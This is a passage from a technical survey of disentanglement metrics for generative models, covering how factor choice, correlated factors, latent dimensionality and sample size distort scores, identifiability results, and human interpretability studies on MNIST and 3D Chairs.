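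Except for modularity, the six scores in the study were strongly correlated on three of the four versions of dSprites but only mildly correlated on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well with each other, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement. DisCo's results divide in roughly the same way, with MIG and DCI mostly on one side and the two scores that hold a factor fixed on the other. In the longer 2020 version, which added a dataset and another score, Locatello and colleagues concluded that the disagreements are systematic and come from both how each score defines disentanglement and how it estimates the relationship between factors and latent variables.

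The study also showed that most of the training objectives act on values drawn at random from the encoder's distribution, while the scores use its mean. Stronger regularisation generally made the random values less correlated with one another but the means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose penalty acts on the means directly.

Choosing a good model without labels proved very difficult. Reconstruction error, the KL divergence and estimated total correlation were not reliable guides to the disentanglement scores. Locatello and colleagues then tried borrowing settings. They picked the setting that scored best in one situation and checked how often it did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in another, always with a new seed:

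| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance performance is about 50%. Tuning β on dSprites and then training on 3D Chairs falls in the right-hand column, where the benefit is small. Duan and colleagues proposed UDR the following year, partly to solve this problem for VAEs.

Locatello and colleagues tested whether disentangled representations reduce the number of labels needed for later tasks, a main reason for wanting them. They used logistic regression or boosted trees to predict the true factors from the latent variables. For each generative model, they divided the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

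The ratio is an imperfect measure of this benefit. A representation with accuracies of 40% and 50% has a ratio of 0.8, while one with 60% and 90% has a ratio of 0.67, although the second is more useful with either number of labels. Most scores correlated with plain accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some extent, on 3D Shapes. But the scores may partly measure how much information the latent variables hold, which would produce this correlation even if disentanglement had no benefit. Locatello and colleagues advise caution because few of their models were well disentangled and they tested only one kind of task. The result is a good reason not to assume that a higher score means fewer labels are needed, but it doesn't prove that disentanglement is useless.

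### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Say where the GAN's latent values came from, and whether the encoder trained on real or generated images. If the factors are measurable, also measure images from both models' generators with the same procedure.
- Score the same factors for every model, with the same labels, bins and formula, and give the result for each factor.
- Use the same number of latent variables. For a GAN, count the codes and the noise separately.
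- Mark every method that had labels in training, including those that only had them for one factor.
- Train each model with at least ten seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 between seeds, the difference between two ten-seed averages has a standard error of 0.03, so a lead below about 0.06 is weak evidence. For pretrained GANs, the number of separately trained generators matters most.
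- Choose hyperparameters without the test labels. Either fix them in advance or publish the results for every setting, and give both families a similar number of attempts.
- Report the mean and standard deviation over all runs, including failed ones. With ten seeds, the best run is typically 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so one paper's best run is not comparable with another's mean.
- Report FID alongside the disentanglement score, from the same number of images and with decoders and generators of similar size.

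## How the choice of factors, latent dimensions and samples changes a score

Every disentanglement score depends on a list of factors, a number of latent variables and a sample of images, as well as on the model. Changing any of the first three can raise or lower the score even if the model stays the same.

### Changing the list of factors

The invented MNIST model with four latent variables had a MIG of 0.29, the average of its normalised gaps for slant (0.68), width (0.37), height (0.03) and brightness (0.06). Leaving out height, which has the smallest gap, raises MIG to 0.37. MIG is 0.53 with only slant and width, and 0.05 with only height and brightness.

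The table below shows these lists and two others, along with two scores computed over the columns of the mutual information table instead of its rows.

| Factors on the list | MIG | MIG-sup | Disentanglement formula from DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, width, height, brightness | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Slant, width, brightness | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Slant, width | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| All four, plus aspect ratio | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
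| Rotation angle, width, height, brightness | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

Cutting the list of factors to slant and width almost doubles MIG but lowers MIG-sup. MIG-sup falls because $z_4$ encodes brightness, which is no longer on the list, so $z_4$ is counted as a variable with a gap of zero.

An imperfect model has unequal gaps across factors, so its MIG, which is the average gap, depends on which factors the researcher includes. Carbonneau and colleagues found that MIG doesn't change when a researcher measures only some of the factors, but they tested perfect representations, in which every factor has a gap of 1 and any selection therefore averages 1.

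Aspect ratio is a redundant factor because it is width divided by height. Height varies little in MNIST, so aspect ratio is nearly a rescaled width, and $z_2$ should have almost as much information about aspect ratio as about width. The table uses assumed values of 0.80 nats for $z_2$ and 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05 nats for the other latent dimensions.

With these values, MIG hardly changes because the new factor's gap of 0.31 is close to the old average. The scores computed down the columns fall because $z_2$ now seems to encode two factors.

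A redundant factor gives extra weight to something already on the list. Suppose a researcher lists slant twice, once as an angle and once as the number of columns the ink shifts per row of pixels. If the bins are equally full, the two versions have identical rows, and MIG rises from 0.29 to 0.37. Listing height twice instead would lower MIG to 0.24.

Replacing slant with the rotation angle changes what the factor measures, because Castro and colleagues' rotation formula also depends on the horizontal spread of the ink. For a digit that slants by 20°, the formula gives 23° if the horizontal spread is 0.3 times the vertical spread and 37° if it is 0.8 times. When the two spreads are equal, as they may be for a round 0, it gives 45° for any lean to the right. A latent variable that controls slant perfectly therefore can't predict the rotation angle without the width variable. The table uses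 assumed values of 0.70 nats for the information $z_1$ has about rotation and 0.35 nats for $z_2$, which reduce MIG to 0.17.

Researchers cannot use a score to decide which list of factors is right, because every formula takes the list as given. For example, a model might have one latent variable for the logarithm of a digit's width and another for the logarithm of its height, where the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. If the listed factors are width and height, the model is perfectly disentangled. But the same digits can also be described by their area and aspect ratio, whose logarithms are the sum and difference of the original two. With those factors, the two latent variables are equally informative about each factor, so MIG is 0.

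Carbonneau and colleagues treat the choice of factors as specific to each application. The first list makes sense for a font designer who wants to set width and height separately. Choosing the list before seeing any scores is important because the four factors above allow 15 different lists, with MIGs from 0.03 to 0.68.

### When the factors are correlated

Castro and colleagues found that thicker digits in MNIST tend to be taller. A correlation like this lowers some scores even for a perfect encoder. If thickness and height are normally distributed with correlation $r$, a latent variable that copies height has

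$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$$

nats of information about thickness. This is 0.22 nats for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.83 nats for 0.9. With five equally full bins per factor, the gap for thickness could fall from 1 to as low as 0.86 in the first case and 0.48 in the second, although nothing is entangled.

Correlation between factors can also make an entangled latent variable look more useful. Suppose a single latent variable encodes the sum of thickness and height, both on the same scale. If thickness and height are independent, the variable explains 50% of the variance in each. If their correlation is 0.6, it explains 80%, so a researcher who looks only at how well the variable predicts thickness could easily conclude that it encodes thickness alone.

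These effects concern the scoring, but correlated factors in the training images also change what a model learns. Suppose half of all digits are thick, half are tall, and 90% are either thick and tall or thin and short. A generator with independent latent variables for thickness and height would make 25% of its digits thick and short, compared with 5% of the real ones. This mismatch lowers the model's average log-likelihood by 0.37 nats per image, which is the mutual information between the factors. Another model could avoid this loss by using one variable to set the thickness and a second to determine whether the height agrees with it. These variables are independent and match the real proportions exactly, but changing the first one changes both thickness and height.

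Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a general version of this for continuous factors. If the factors are correlated and the model's prior makes its latent variables independent, a disentangled model can't match the distribution of the data as well as an entangled one. VAEs are trained to approximate that distribution, so their training objective may work against disentanglement.

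To see how much this matters in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them unsupervised. The unsupervised ones covered six kinds of VAE, each with six settings and five seeds, on versions of 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D in which one pair of factors was correlated. With both factors rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they drew the pair with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

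and drew all other factors independently. A smaller σ means a stronger link. For finely divided factors, σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 correspond to correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

They measured the result with a pairwise entanglement score. It starts from a table of each latent variable's importance for predicting each factor and deletes every entry below a threshold. The score for two factors is the highest threshold at which shared latent variables still connect them. In the invented mutual information table, for example, $z_2$ connects width and height until the threshold passes 0.40, its entry for height.

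| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, object size and azimuth | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 3D Shapes, median of other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| dSprites, median of other pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
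| MPI3D, median of other pairs | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On 3D Shapes, the strongest correlation made the correlated pair of factors almost five times as entangled, while the other pairs hardly changed. The effect was in the same direction on dSprites and MPI3D but much smaller. FactorVAE had the largest increase on 3D Shapes, from 0.03 to 0.48, probably because it penalises total correlation, which is high when latent variables accurately encode correlated factors.

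Traversals showed that, with strong correlation, one latent variable typically changed size and azimuth together along their usual relationship, and another captured the smaller deviations from it. On MNIST, the equivalent would be one variable for "thick and tall" and another for "thick for its height". The models could still reconstruct combinations they had never seen, such as a large object at a small azimuth, so they had not lost the ability to represent the two factors separately.

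The standard scores mostly failed to detect the entanglement that comes from training on correlated factors. Träuble and colleagues found no clear trend with the strength of the correlation in any of the overall scores they computed, on either correlated or uncorrelated test images. One reason is that these scores average over all the factors, and only one of the 15 pairs formed by the six factors in 3D Shapes was correlated. Of the 180 models trained with the strongest correlation, the one with the best DCI score still mixed size and azimuth across two latent variables. When computed on only the two correlated factors, DCI did track the entanglement, but the other scores showed little or no trend.

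This makes some later claims of robustness hard to judge. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trained its model on versions of 3D Shapes with up to three correlated pairs of factors. Its FactorVAE score was 0.98 without correlation and between 0.93 and 1.00 with it, and its DCI score fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. The paper concludes that the method handles correlation well. However, it used only three seeds and the kind of overall scores that had shown no clear trend for Träuble and colleagues. The strength of the correlation is also unclear, because the text describes a correlation of 0.1 but the results table gives σ = 0.1, which would be a correlation of about 0.94 under the formula above.

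A small number of labels can reduce entanglement. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled latent variables to the two factors, then replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. For the strongest correlation, the pair's entanglement on 3D Shapes fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often produced a perfect DCI score. Both methods need information that an unsupervised model doesn't have.

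*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even a model trained with full labels can't encode correlated factors in independent groups of latent variables, and proposes conditional independence as a better aim. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) reports the practical trade-off on several datasets, including one based on MNIST. Methods that enforced plain independence left little information shared between groups of latent variables, but they predicted the factors less accurately than methods without that constraint, which left more information shared.

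That paper trains on correlated images and scores on uncorrelated ones, which is a good way to separate the effect of correlation in the test set from what the model has learned. Plain MNIST has no uncorrelated test set, but a researcher can approximate one by dividing digits into cells by thickness and height and drawing the same number from each cell. The rarest combination, probably very thick and very short digits, will limit how many can be drawn from each.

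### Encoders with known faults

Like Carbonneau and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues tested the scores on constructed representations, but they also varied how the factors depend on one another and how many latent variables there are. Their main tests cover DCI's disentanglement score and two others:

- $R^2$ is the share of a factor's variance that a regression on all the latent variables explains in held-out data, averaged over the factors. It measures explicitness.
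- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs factors with latent variables one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation. The score is the average absolute correlation of these pairs.

MCC is rare in the literature on MNIST and 3D Chairs but common in research on identifiability, the question of when a method is guaranteed to recover the true factors. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on two branches of that research. MCC appeared in 25 of them, $R^2$ in nine and DCI in two.

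They set out four requirements for a score and judged each score against them:

| Requirement | MCC | $R^2$ | DCI disentanglement | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between factors doesn't affect it | no | yes | partly | no |
| It is 1 if the encoder keeps every independently varying factor, and lower otherwise | no | partly | partly | no |
| Extra latent variables don't affect it | no | no | no | no |
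| It is near 0 for pure noise | no | yes | partly | partly |

MCC does badly on the first requirement because a mixed variable correlates well with either factor when the factors correlate with each other. Joshi and colleagues derive the exact relationship. If one latent variable is $t + \varepsilon h$ and the other is $\varepsilon t + h$, where $t$ and $h$ are factors with equal variance and correlation $\rho$, each variable's correlation with its own factor is

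$$\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}$$

With only these two factors, this is also the MCC. The table applies it to a moderate mixture and to the extreme case in which both latent variables are the same sum:

| Correlation between factors | MCC, ε = 0.5 | MCC, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The mixing is the same in every row, but MCC approaches 1 as the correlation grows. With ε = 1, the two latent variables are identical, so they can't be used to tell a thick, short digit from a thin, tall one. Their MCC is still 0.97 at a correlation of 0.9.

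MIG has the opposite fault. Its score for a perfect encoder of five or more factors fell from about 0.8 when the factors were uncorrelated to about 0.2 at a correlation of 0.99. DCI was more stable and separated entangled encoders from perfect ones better than MCC did. But with ten factors, DCI dropped almost to zero even with moderate linear mixing, so it could hardly distinguish a slightly mixed code from a badly mixed one.

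Joshi and colleagues recommend $R^2$ when factors are correlated, but $R^2$ is unaffected by correlation partly because it does not penalize mixing. A regression can recover the factors from any invertible mixture of them, so such a mixture gets a perfect $R^2$. The score can show that the latent variables contain both thickness and height, but not whether the model has separated them.

### Lost and redundant factors

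To test the second requirement, Joshi and colleagues started with ten factors and removed latent variables one at a time, leaving the others perfect. When the factors were independent, MCC stayed at 1 even with one latent variable left, because it averages only over matched pairs. $R^2$ fell in proportion to the number of factors lost.

They prove that, with unlimited data, DCI's disentanglement score stays at 1 however many factors are missing, but in their experiment with 1,000 samples it declined steadily. The perfect score for an encoder that has lost nine of ten factors is therefore a theoretical limit that they did not measure. The proof assumes that a latent variable has almost no importance for a factor it can't predict. Common implementations of tree-based predictors instead rescale the importances to add up to 1 for every factor, even when the prediction is useless. A single remaining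 latent variable would then have an importance of 1 for all ten factors and a disentanglement score of 0. This may explain the decline, and it means that two DCI implementations can give a model with missing factors scores at opposite ends of the scale.

Omitting a latent variable does no harm if its factor is redundant. In one test, a factor was the cube of another, and an encoder that omitted it still scored close to 1 on both $R^2$ and DCI, as it should. But when a factor depended on two others together, every score either fell after the harmless omission or, like MCC, was unaffected by omissions of any kind.

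Several measurements on MNIST have this second form. The area of a digit's ink is roughly its stroke length times its thickness, and aspect ratio depends on both width and height. A model with good variables for length and thickness may therefore score lower because it lacks one for area. Redundant factors also lowered DCI for encoders that copied every factor perfectly, because a tree can predict the redundant factor from either of two latent variables. Leaving such factors off the list, or reporting them separately, is safest.

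### More latent variables

Some formulas contain the number of latent variables. DCI's completeness score, which measures compactness, uses it as the base of the logarithm. If a factor is spread equally over two of $D$ latent variables, completeness is $1-\ln 2/\ln D$:

| Latent variables | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.80 |

Adding 28 unused latent variables to a model with four would raise its completeness from 0.50 to 0.80 without changing how the model encodes the factor. The disentanglement formula depends on the number of factors in the same way, so a variable that mixes two factors equally scores 0 when there are two factors in total and 0.50 when there are four.

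The number of latent variables also limits which combinations of modularity and compactness are possible. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that perfect modularity implies perfect compactness when a model has as many latent variables as factors and represents every factor. They suggest that this is one reason scores for the two properties sometimes agree. With more latent variables than factors, a perfectly modular model can still spread a factor over several of them.

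Joshi and colleagues found a stronger effect with linear mixtures of five factors. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of latent variables increased from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, even though every latent variable was still a mixture. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to be close to a single factor, and the predictor relies on those. With five random mixtures of five independent factors, the mixture closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.69 with it. With 50 mixtures, the correlation is about 0.90.

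A model with 64 latent variables has an advantage over one with ten on this score. The larger code arguably should score higher, since it contains some nearly clean variables, but that doesn't mean the encoder has separated the factors.

Extra latent variables can also lower a score. When Joshi and colleagues encoded each factor in several variables that depended on that factor alone, MCC fell from about 0.85 with two variables per factor to about 0.65 with ten. The two variables were a sine and a cosine, so a model that encodes a chair's azimuth as a position on a circle would also get a lower MCC. DCI stayed close to 1 for these encoders.

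### Small samples and pure noise

With few images, unrelated quantities can seem related by chance, and scores that pick the best match from many latent variables exaggerate this. Joshi and colleagues scored latent variables made of random numbers. MCC was about 0.3 with ten samples per latent variable, about 0.5 with five and 0.83 with two. $R^2$ remained near zero because it is computed from predictions on held-out data. DCI was reliable with large samples but somewhat too high with small ones.

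The definition of MCC can't account for a score as high as 0.83. With ten latent variables and 20 samples, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the largest of ten averages about 0.42. Pairing factors and variables one to one can only lower that average. The paper that reports the 0.83 gives a theoretical estimate of 0.48 for this case. Perhaps its implementation fits the latent variables to the factors before computing correlations, which would inflate the score further. Either way, noise scores well above zero, but how far above depends on the implementation.

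Chance correlations are rarely a problem for measured attributes on MNIST. With ten latent variables and 10,000 test digits, the largest is about 0.02. They could easily be a problem on 3D Chairs if a researcher labels leg style by hand. With 100 labelled chairs and 32 latent variables, the largest chance correlation for each label averages about 0.23.

Scores also need enough samples to be stable. Carbonneau and colleagues scored random mixtures of factors with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples and compared the results with those for 100,000. With 1,000 samples, most scores were already fair estimates of the 100,000-sample results. Joshi and colleagues found that, with five factors, DCI needed at least about 500 samples and was very uncertain below 200, while MIG returned no value at 50.

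The number of images can overstate the sample size. 3D Chairs has 86,366 images but only 1,393 chair models, and all 62 views of a chair have the same legs, so the sample size for leg style is closer to 1,393. If views of the same chair appear in both the training and test data for DCI, the predictor can also infer leg style from features that identify the chair, which makes explicitness look too high. Splitting the data by chair model prevents this. MNIST has a milder version of the problem because digits by the same writer tend to share a slant.

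Joshi and colleagues note that they built all their encoders from formulas, so their study doesn't show how often trained models have these faults. They also note that it doesn't cover encoders with random output or discrete factors, such as the digit class or a chair's leg style.

### Checks for MNIST and 3D Chairs

These results suggest computing each score on three reference codes, with the same images, factor values and settings as for the model:

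- **A random code.** Shuffle the model's latent vectors among the images, so that each image gets another's. This keeps the number and distribution of the latent variables but destroys their relationship with the factors. Repeating it 100 times shows how high the score can go by chance.
- **A perfect code.** Use the factor values themselves as the latent variables. On MNIST these are the measured slant, width and so on, and on 3D Chairs the azimuth can be a single number or a sine and a cosine.
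- **A rotated code.** Put the factors on the same scale, then replace each pair with its sum and difference. All the information is still there, but every latent variable mixes two factors.

For four independent, normally distributed factors and a very large sample, the results should be close to these:

| Code | MIG | DCI disentanglement, forest | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
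| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 |

An MCC of 0.7 is not evidence of separation. On real digits, the perfect code will probably score below 1 on MIG because the factors are correlated, so its score is a more realistic target for a model than 1. If a model has a MIG of 0.29 and the perfect code has 0.80, correlation and binning explain part of the model's shortfall from 1, but most of it has another cause.

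The perfect code is also useful for testing the bins. Suppose a factor follows a normal distribution and has five equally full bins, while the latent variable has 20 bins of equal width between −4 and 4. Some latent bins straddle the boundary between two factor bins, so even an exact copy of the factor gets a gap of only about 0.83. With 20 equally full latent bins, the boundaries coincide and the gap is 1. Repeating each model's score with 10, 20 and 40 bins is worthwhile because it can reveal that the order of two models depends on the bins.

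A model that scores about as low as the rotated code may have found the factors but mixed them. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for a rotation that makes the latent variables independent, can sometimes undo the mixing. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* reports that applying ICA to a plain autoencoder after training gave state-of-the-art disentanglement on synthetic benchmarks. ICA assumes that the factors are independent, so it is less likely to separate thickness and height, which are correlated, than azimuth and chair width.

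Leaving out one factor at a time shows how much a score depends on the factor list. For the invented MNIST model, MIG is 0.16 without slant, 0.26 without width, 0.36 without brightness and 0.37 without height. If a model's lead over another disappears when one factor is left out, the lead depends on that factor. For correlated pairs such as thickness and height, computing DCI on the pair alone also helps, because Träuble and colleagues found that no other standard score revealed the entanglement.

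One way to test whether the sample is large enough is to score several random halves of the images. If their average score differs clearly from the score on the full set, the full set is probably too small as well. On 3D Chairs, all images of a chair model should go in the same half.

Finally, papers should report the score for each factor alongside the average. A model with a gap of 0.29 for every factor would have the same MIG as the invented model, but the invented model would be better for controlling slant and worse for controlling height.

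## What a high score says about interpretability

People usually want a disentangled model because they hope to understand and control it. Papers often move straight from a high score to the conclusion that a representation is interpretable, but that conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The factors on the list are the ones the user cares about.
2. The latent variables track those factors.
3. People can work out what each latent variable does.
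4. All of this still holds for images unlike the ones in the test.

A disentanglement score measures only whether the latent variables track a given list of factors. Researchers compute it without human participants, usually on images much like the training images.

No score can show which list of factors is right, as with width and height versus area and aspect ratio. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. One latent variable for temperature and one for current capture everything, but an engineer who wants to set the voltage would find a model with temperature and voltage much easier to use. Similarly, a model might score well on all five Morpho-MNIST attributes and still be no help to someone who wants to open or close the loop of a digit, because none of the five measures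 that.

### Rotating the latent space

There is also a theoretical obstacle to learning latent variables that track the factors. Suppose a generator makes digits from two independent latent variables, each with a standard normal distribution. The first, $z_1$, sets the slant, and the second, $z_2$, sets the width. Now rotate the latent space by 45°:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

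Each new variable has a variance of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$, so they are independent standard normal variables, like the original pair. A second generator could undo the rotation of $u_1$ and $u_2$ and then do what the first one does. It would produce every digit with the same probability as the first, but raising $u_1$ by 1 would raise both slant and width by 0.71.

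The scores for the two versions are very different:

| Score | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0 |
| SAP | 1 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 0 |
| FactorVAE score (chance is 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| $R^2$ from both latent variables | 1 | 1 |

Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a model has two or more independent latent variables, they can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on every old one, but the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones. The result also holds for distributions that aren't normal. For example, if two variables are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can convert each to a normal variable, rotate the pair and convert back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, −0.71) and finally (0.76, 0.24).

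An unsupervised method is trained only on images, and the two generators produce the same distribution of images. The method therefore has to learn the same representation in both cases, and that representation must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of latent variables. More unlabelled images would not help to distinguish the two sets.

Unsupervised disentanglement may still succeed in some cases. The theorem covers arbitrary generative models, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. This requires a model biased toward some solutions, and data for which those solutions are the right ones. VAEs have such a bias because they tend to behave locally like principal component analysis, and UDR relies on this tendency. Labels can also identify the right solution. In the example above, one digit of known slant and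 width, neither of them average, would be enough to work out the angle of the rotation.

The theorem is about learning, so it does not make scores with labels meaningless. As the table shows, those scores differ between the two versions. The risk is in tuning a method on dSprites and then trusting it on 3D Chairs, where no label would show that the method had rotated leg style and seat width into each other.

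### Guarantees from identifiability research

Researchers who study identifiability ask which assumptions rule out the unwanted versions. A method identifies the factors up to a certain class of changes if the latent variables it learns can differ from the true factors only by a change in that class. Joshi and colleagues list three standard classes. The strictest allows only reordering and rescaling the factors. Another allows reordering them and applying a separate invertible function to each. The third allows any invertible linear mixture, including the 45° rotation, so we learn little from this guarantee about whether anyone can read the individual variables.

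*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) reviews several ways to guarantee that the true latent variables can be recovered. Some methods use additional information, such as the time or group each observation belongs to, and assume that the latent variables are independent given that information. Others restrict the generator, for example to piecewise linear functions. More recent methods assume that each latent variable affects only some of the pixels.

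Nguyen and Fu's own method, DICA, needs none of these assumptions. It uses the generator's Jacobian $J$, a table of how strongly each pixel responds to a small change in each latent variable. DICA trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the images while making

$$\log\det(J^\top J)$$

as large as possible. The determinant is large when the latent variables have strong effects that differ from one another. To stop it from growing without limit, DICA also limits each pixel's total sensitivity, which is the sum of the absolute values in its row.

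A toy image with four pixels shows how this limit can rule out a rotation. Suppose $z_1$ brightens the first pixel and darkens the second, while $z_2$ does the same to the third and fourth:

| Pixel | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

The determinant is 4 for both versions, but each pixel's total sensitivity is 1 in the original and 1.41 after the rotation. If that sensitivity is limited to 1, the rotated entries must shrink to 0.5, which reduces the determinant to 1. The original therefore scores higher under DICA.

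The guarantee requires "sufficiently diverse influence", which roughly means that every latent variable has one pixel that it dominates and brightens and another that it dominates and darkens. The latent variables may be correlated, as thickness and height might be in MNIST. If the condition holds, DICA recovers the true latent variables up to reordering and an invertible function of each variable. The proof also assumes noiseless data, unlimited samples and a sufficiently flexible network.

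Nobody can check the condition on real digits, because it concerns the unknown process that generated them. It may well fail, because changing the slant brightens some pixels at the edges of a stroke and darkens others, and changing the width affects many of the same pixels. There may be no pixels that either factor dominates.

Nguyen and Fu tested DICA on simulated gene activity in which five regulators control 178 genes. DICA's MCC between learned and true variables was close to 1, compared with 0.66 for a method that assumes sparse effects and 0.57 for a plain autoencoder. However, in their synthetic experiments they tuned all the methods on separate data with known latent values, which an unsupervised user wouldn't have.

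Nguyen and Fu also trained DICA on MNIST, with ten latent variables. They encoded test digits and moved one variable at a time by up to four standard deviations up or down. Raising one variable turned 3s into 9s, and raising another turned 5s into 4s. Lowering a third made 0s look like 6s, and lowering a fourth made 2s look like 0s. They show only these four variables, each for a single digit class, so we can't tell what the variable that turns a 3 into a 9 does to a 7. They acknowledge that some of the ten variables have no clear meaning and that some changes distort the digits so much that they no longer look like handwriting.

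Nguyen and Fu suspect that the network architecture is unsuited to disentanglement and that the optimisation needs work, because they applied their training objective without adapting it to images. But a better network might not solve the problem. The theorem only guarantees recovery of the variables that generated the data, and people may not have words for those variables.

### A stricter test of single latent variables

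The standard scores can also be wrong about whether latent variables track the factors. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, a 2023 paper by Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz, identifies two reasons. One is that some information may exist only in combinations of latent variables. The other is that most scores match each factor to its best latent variable separately, so they may match two factors to the same one.

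Suppose the images show blue or yellow squares and circles. One latent variable predicts colour with 75% accuracy and shape with 75% accuracy, and the other is noise. If the second variable now learns to predict shape with 70% accuracy, the model has moved closer to disentanglement, because it has a separate variable for shape. But MIG, SAP and DCI all fall. Mahon and colleagues therefore match factors to latent variables one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total mutual information. They then compute two new scores:

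- Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy with which a factor's own latent variable predicts it, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100.
- Neuron knockout (NK) is the number of percentage points of accuracy that a small neural network loses when it has to predict the factor without that latent variable.

In a disentangled model, both should be high. These are the average results on 3D Shapes:

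| Model | SNC | Accuracy with all latent variables | NK |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 19.9 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 20.1 | 99.9 | 8.1 |
| FactorVAE | 16.9 | 98.1 | 16.8 |
| PartedVAE | 43.8 | 96.2 | 60.2 |

For the β-VAE, the whole set of latent variables predicts the factors almost perfectly, but the variable assigned to a factor predicts it poorly on its own. Removing that variable lowers the prediction score by only 8 points, so most of its information about the factor must also be in the other variables. Someone who looked only at the variable assigned to object colour would badly underestimate what the model has encoded about colour.

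However, SNC is a harsh test because it sorts the latent variable into as many bins as the factor has values and counts only exact matches. A variable that is always one shade off among ten colours would score about as low as noise, even though a person could easily see what it does. SNC would also penalise a chair model that encodes azimuth as a sine and a cosine, because neither alone determines the angle. Mahon and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy has a benefit, since a model that encodes a factor in several places can lose one latent variable and still function.

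### What people can do with the latent variables

None of these scores involves a person. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed people two images from the same model, gave them a slider for each continuous latent variable, and asked them to move the sliders until the first image matched the second. For MNIST, a match meant 75% agreement between the two images, and participants could skip a digit after 45 seconds. Ross and colleagues expected people to succeed more often and more quickly if they understood what the sliders did.

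The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the analysis included 15 for each MNIST model. Each person tried to match seven digits. The table covers the models with five latent variables. InfoGAN and the semi-supervised model also had buttons for a discrete variable.

| Model | Labels in training | Digits matched | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
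| Plain autoencoder | none | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | none | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | none | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | none | 62% | 5.0 |
| Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | digit class | 73% | 3.4 |

This is some of the best evidence that disentangling methods help people on a real dataset. The β-TCVAE beat the plain autoencoder by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 9. That is suggestive, but it wouldn't pass the strict threshold Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 statistical tests. The model people found easiest had learned the digit class from labels, and the plain VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder.

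The comparison probably makes the hardest models look easier than they are, because Ross and colleagues excluded participants who matched no digits. They kept 88% of participants for the semi-supervised model with ten latent variables, but only 42% for the autoencoder with ten. The comparison may also favour the β-TCVAE, which reconstructs digits less accurately than the autoencoder and so may give participants fewer different digits to search through. Ross and colleagues reply that the semi-supervised model reconstructs digits better than the β-TCVAE and still did better in the task.

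In a separate study, ten students described what they were doing and named the sliders if they could. For one of the β-TCVAE's variables, they suggested "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". They agreed more about the semi-supervised model, where the names for one variable included "LR Skew", "Rotation" and "rotate". People can therefore each find a variable meaningful but disagree about what it means. More variables also made models harder to understand. Students rated their understanding of the semi-supervised model at an average of 3.6 out of 5 with five latent variables and 2.4 with ten, although only five students tried each version.

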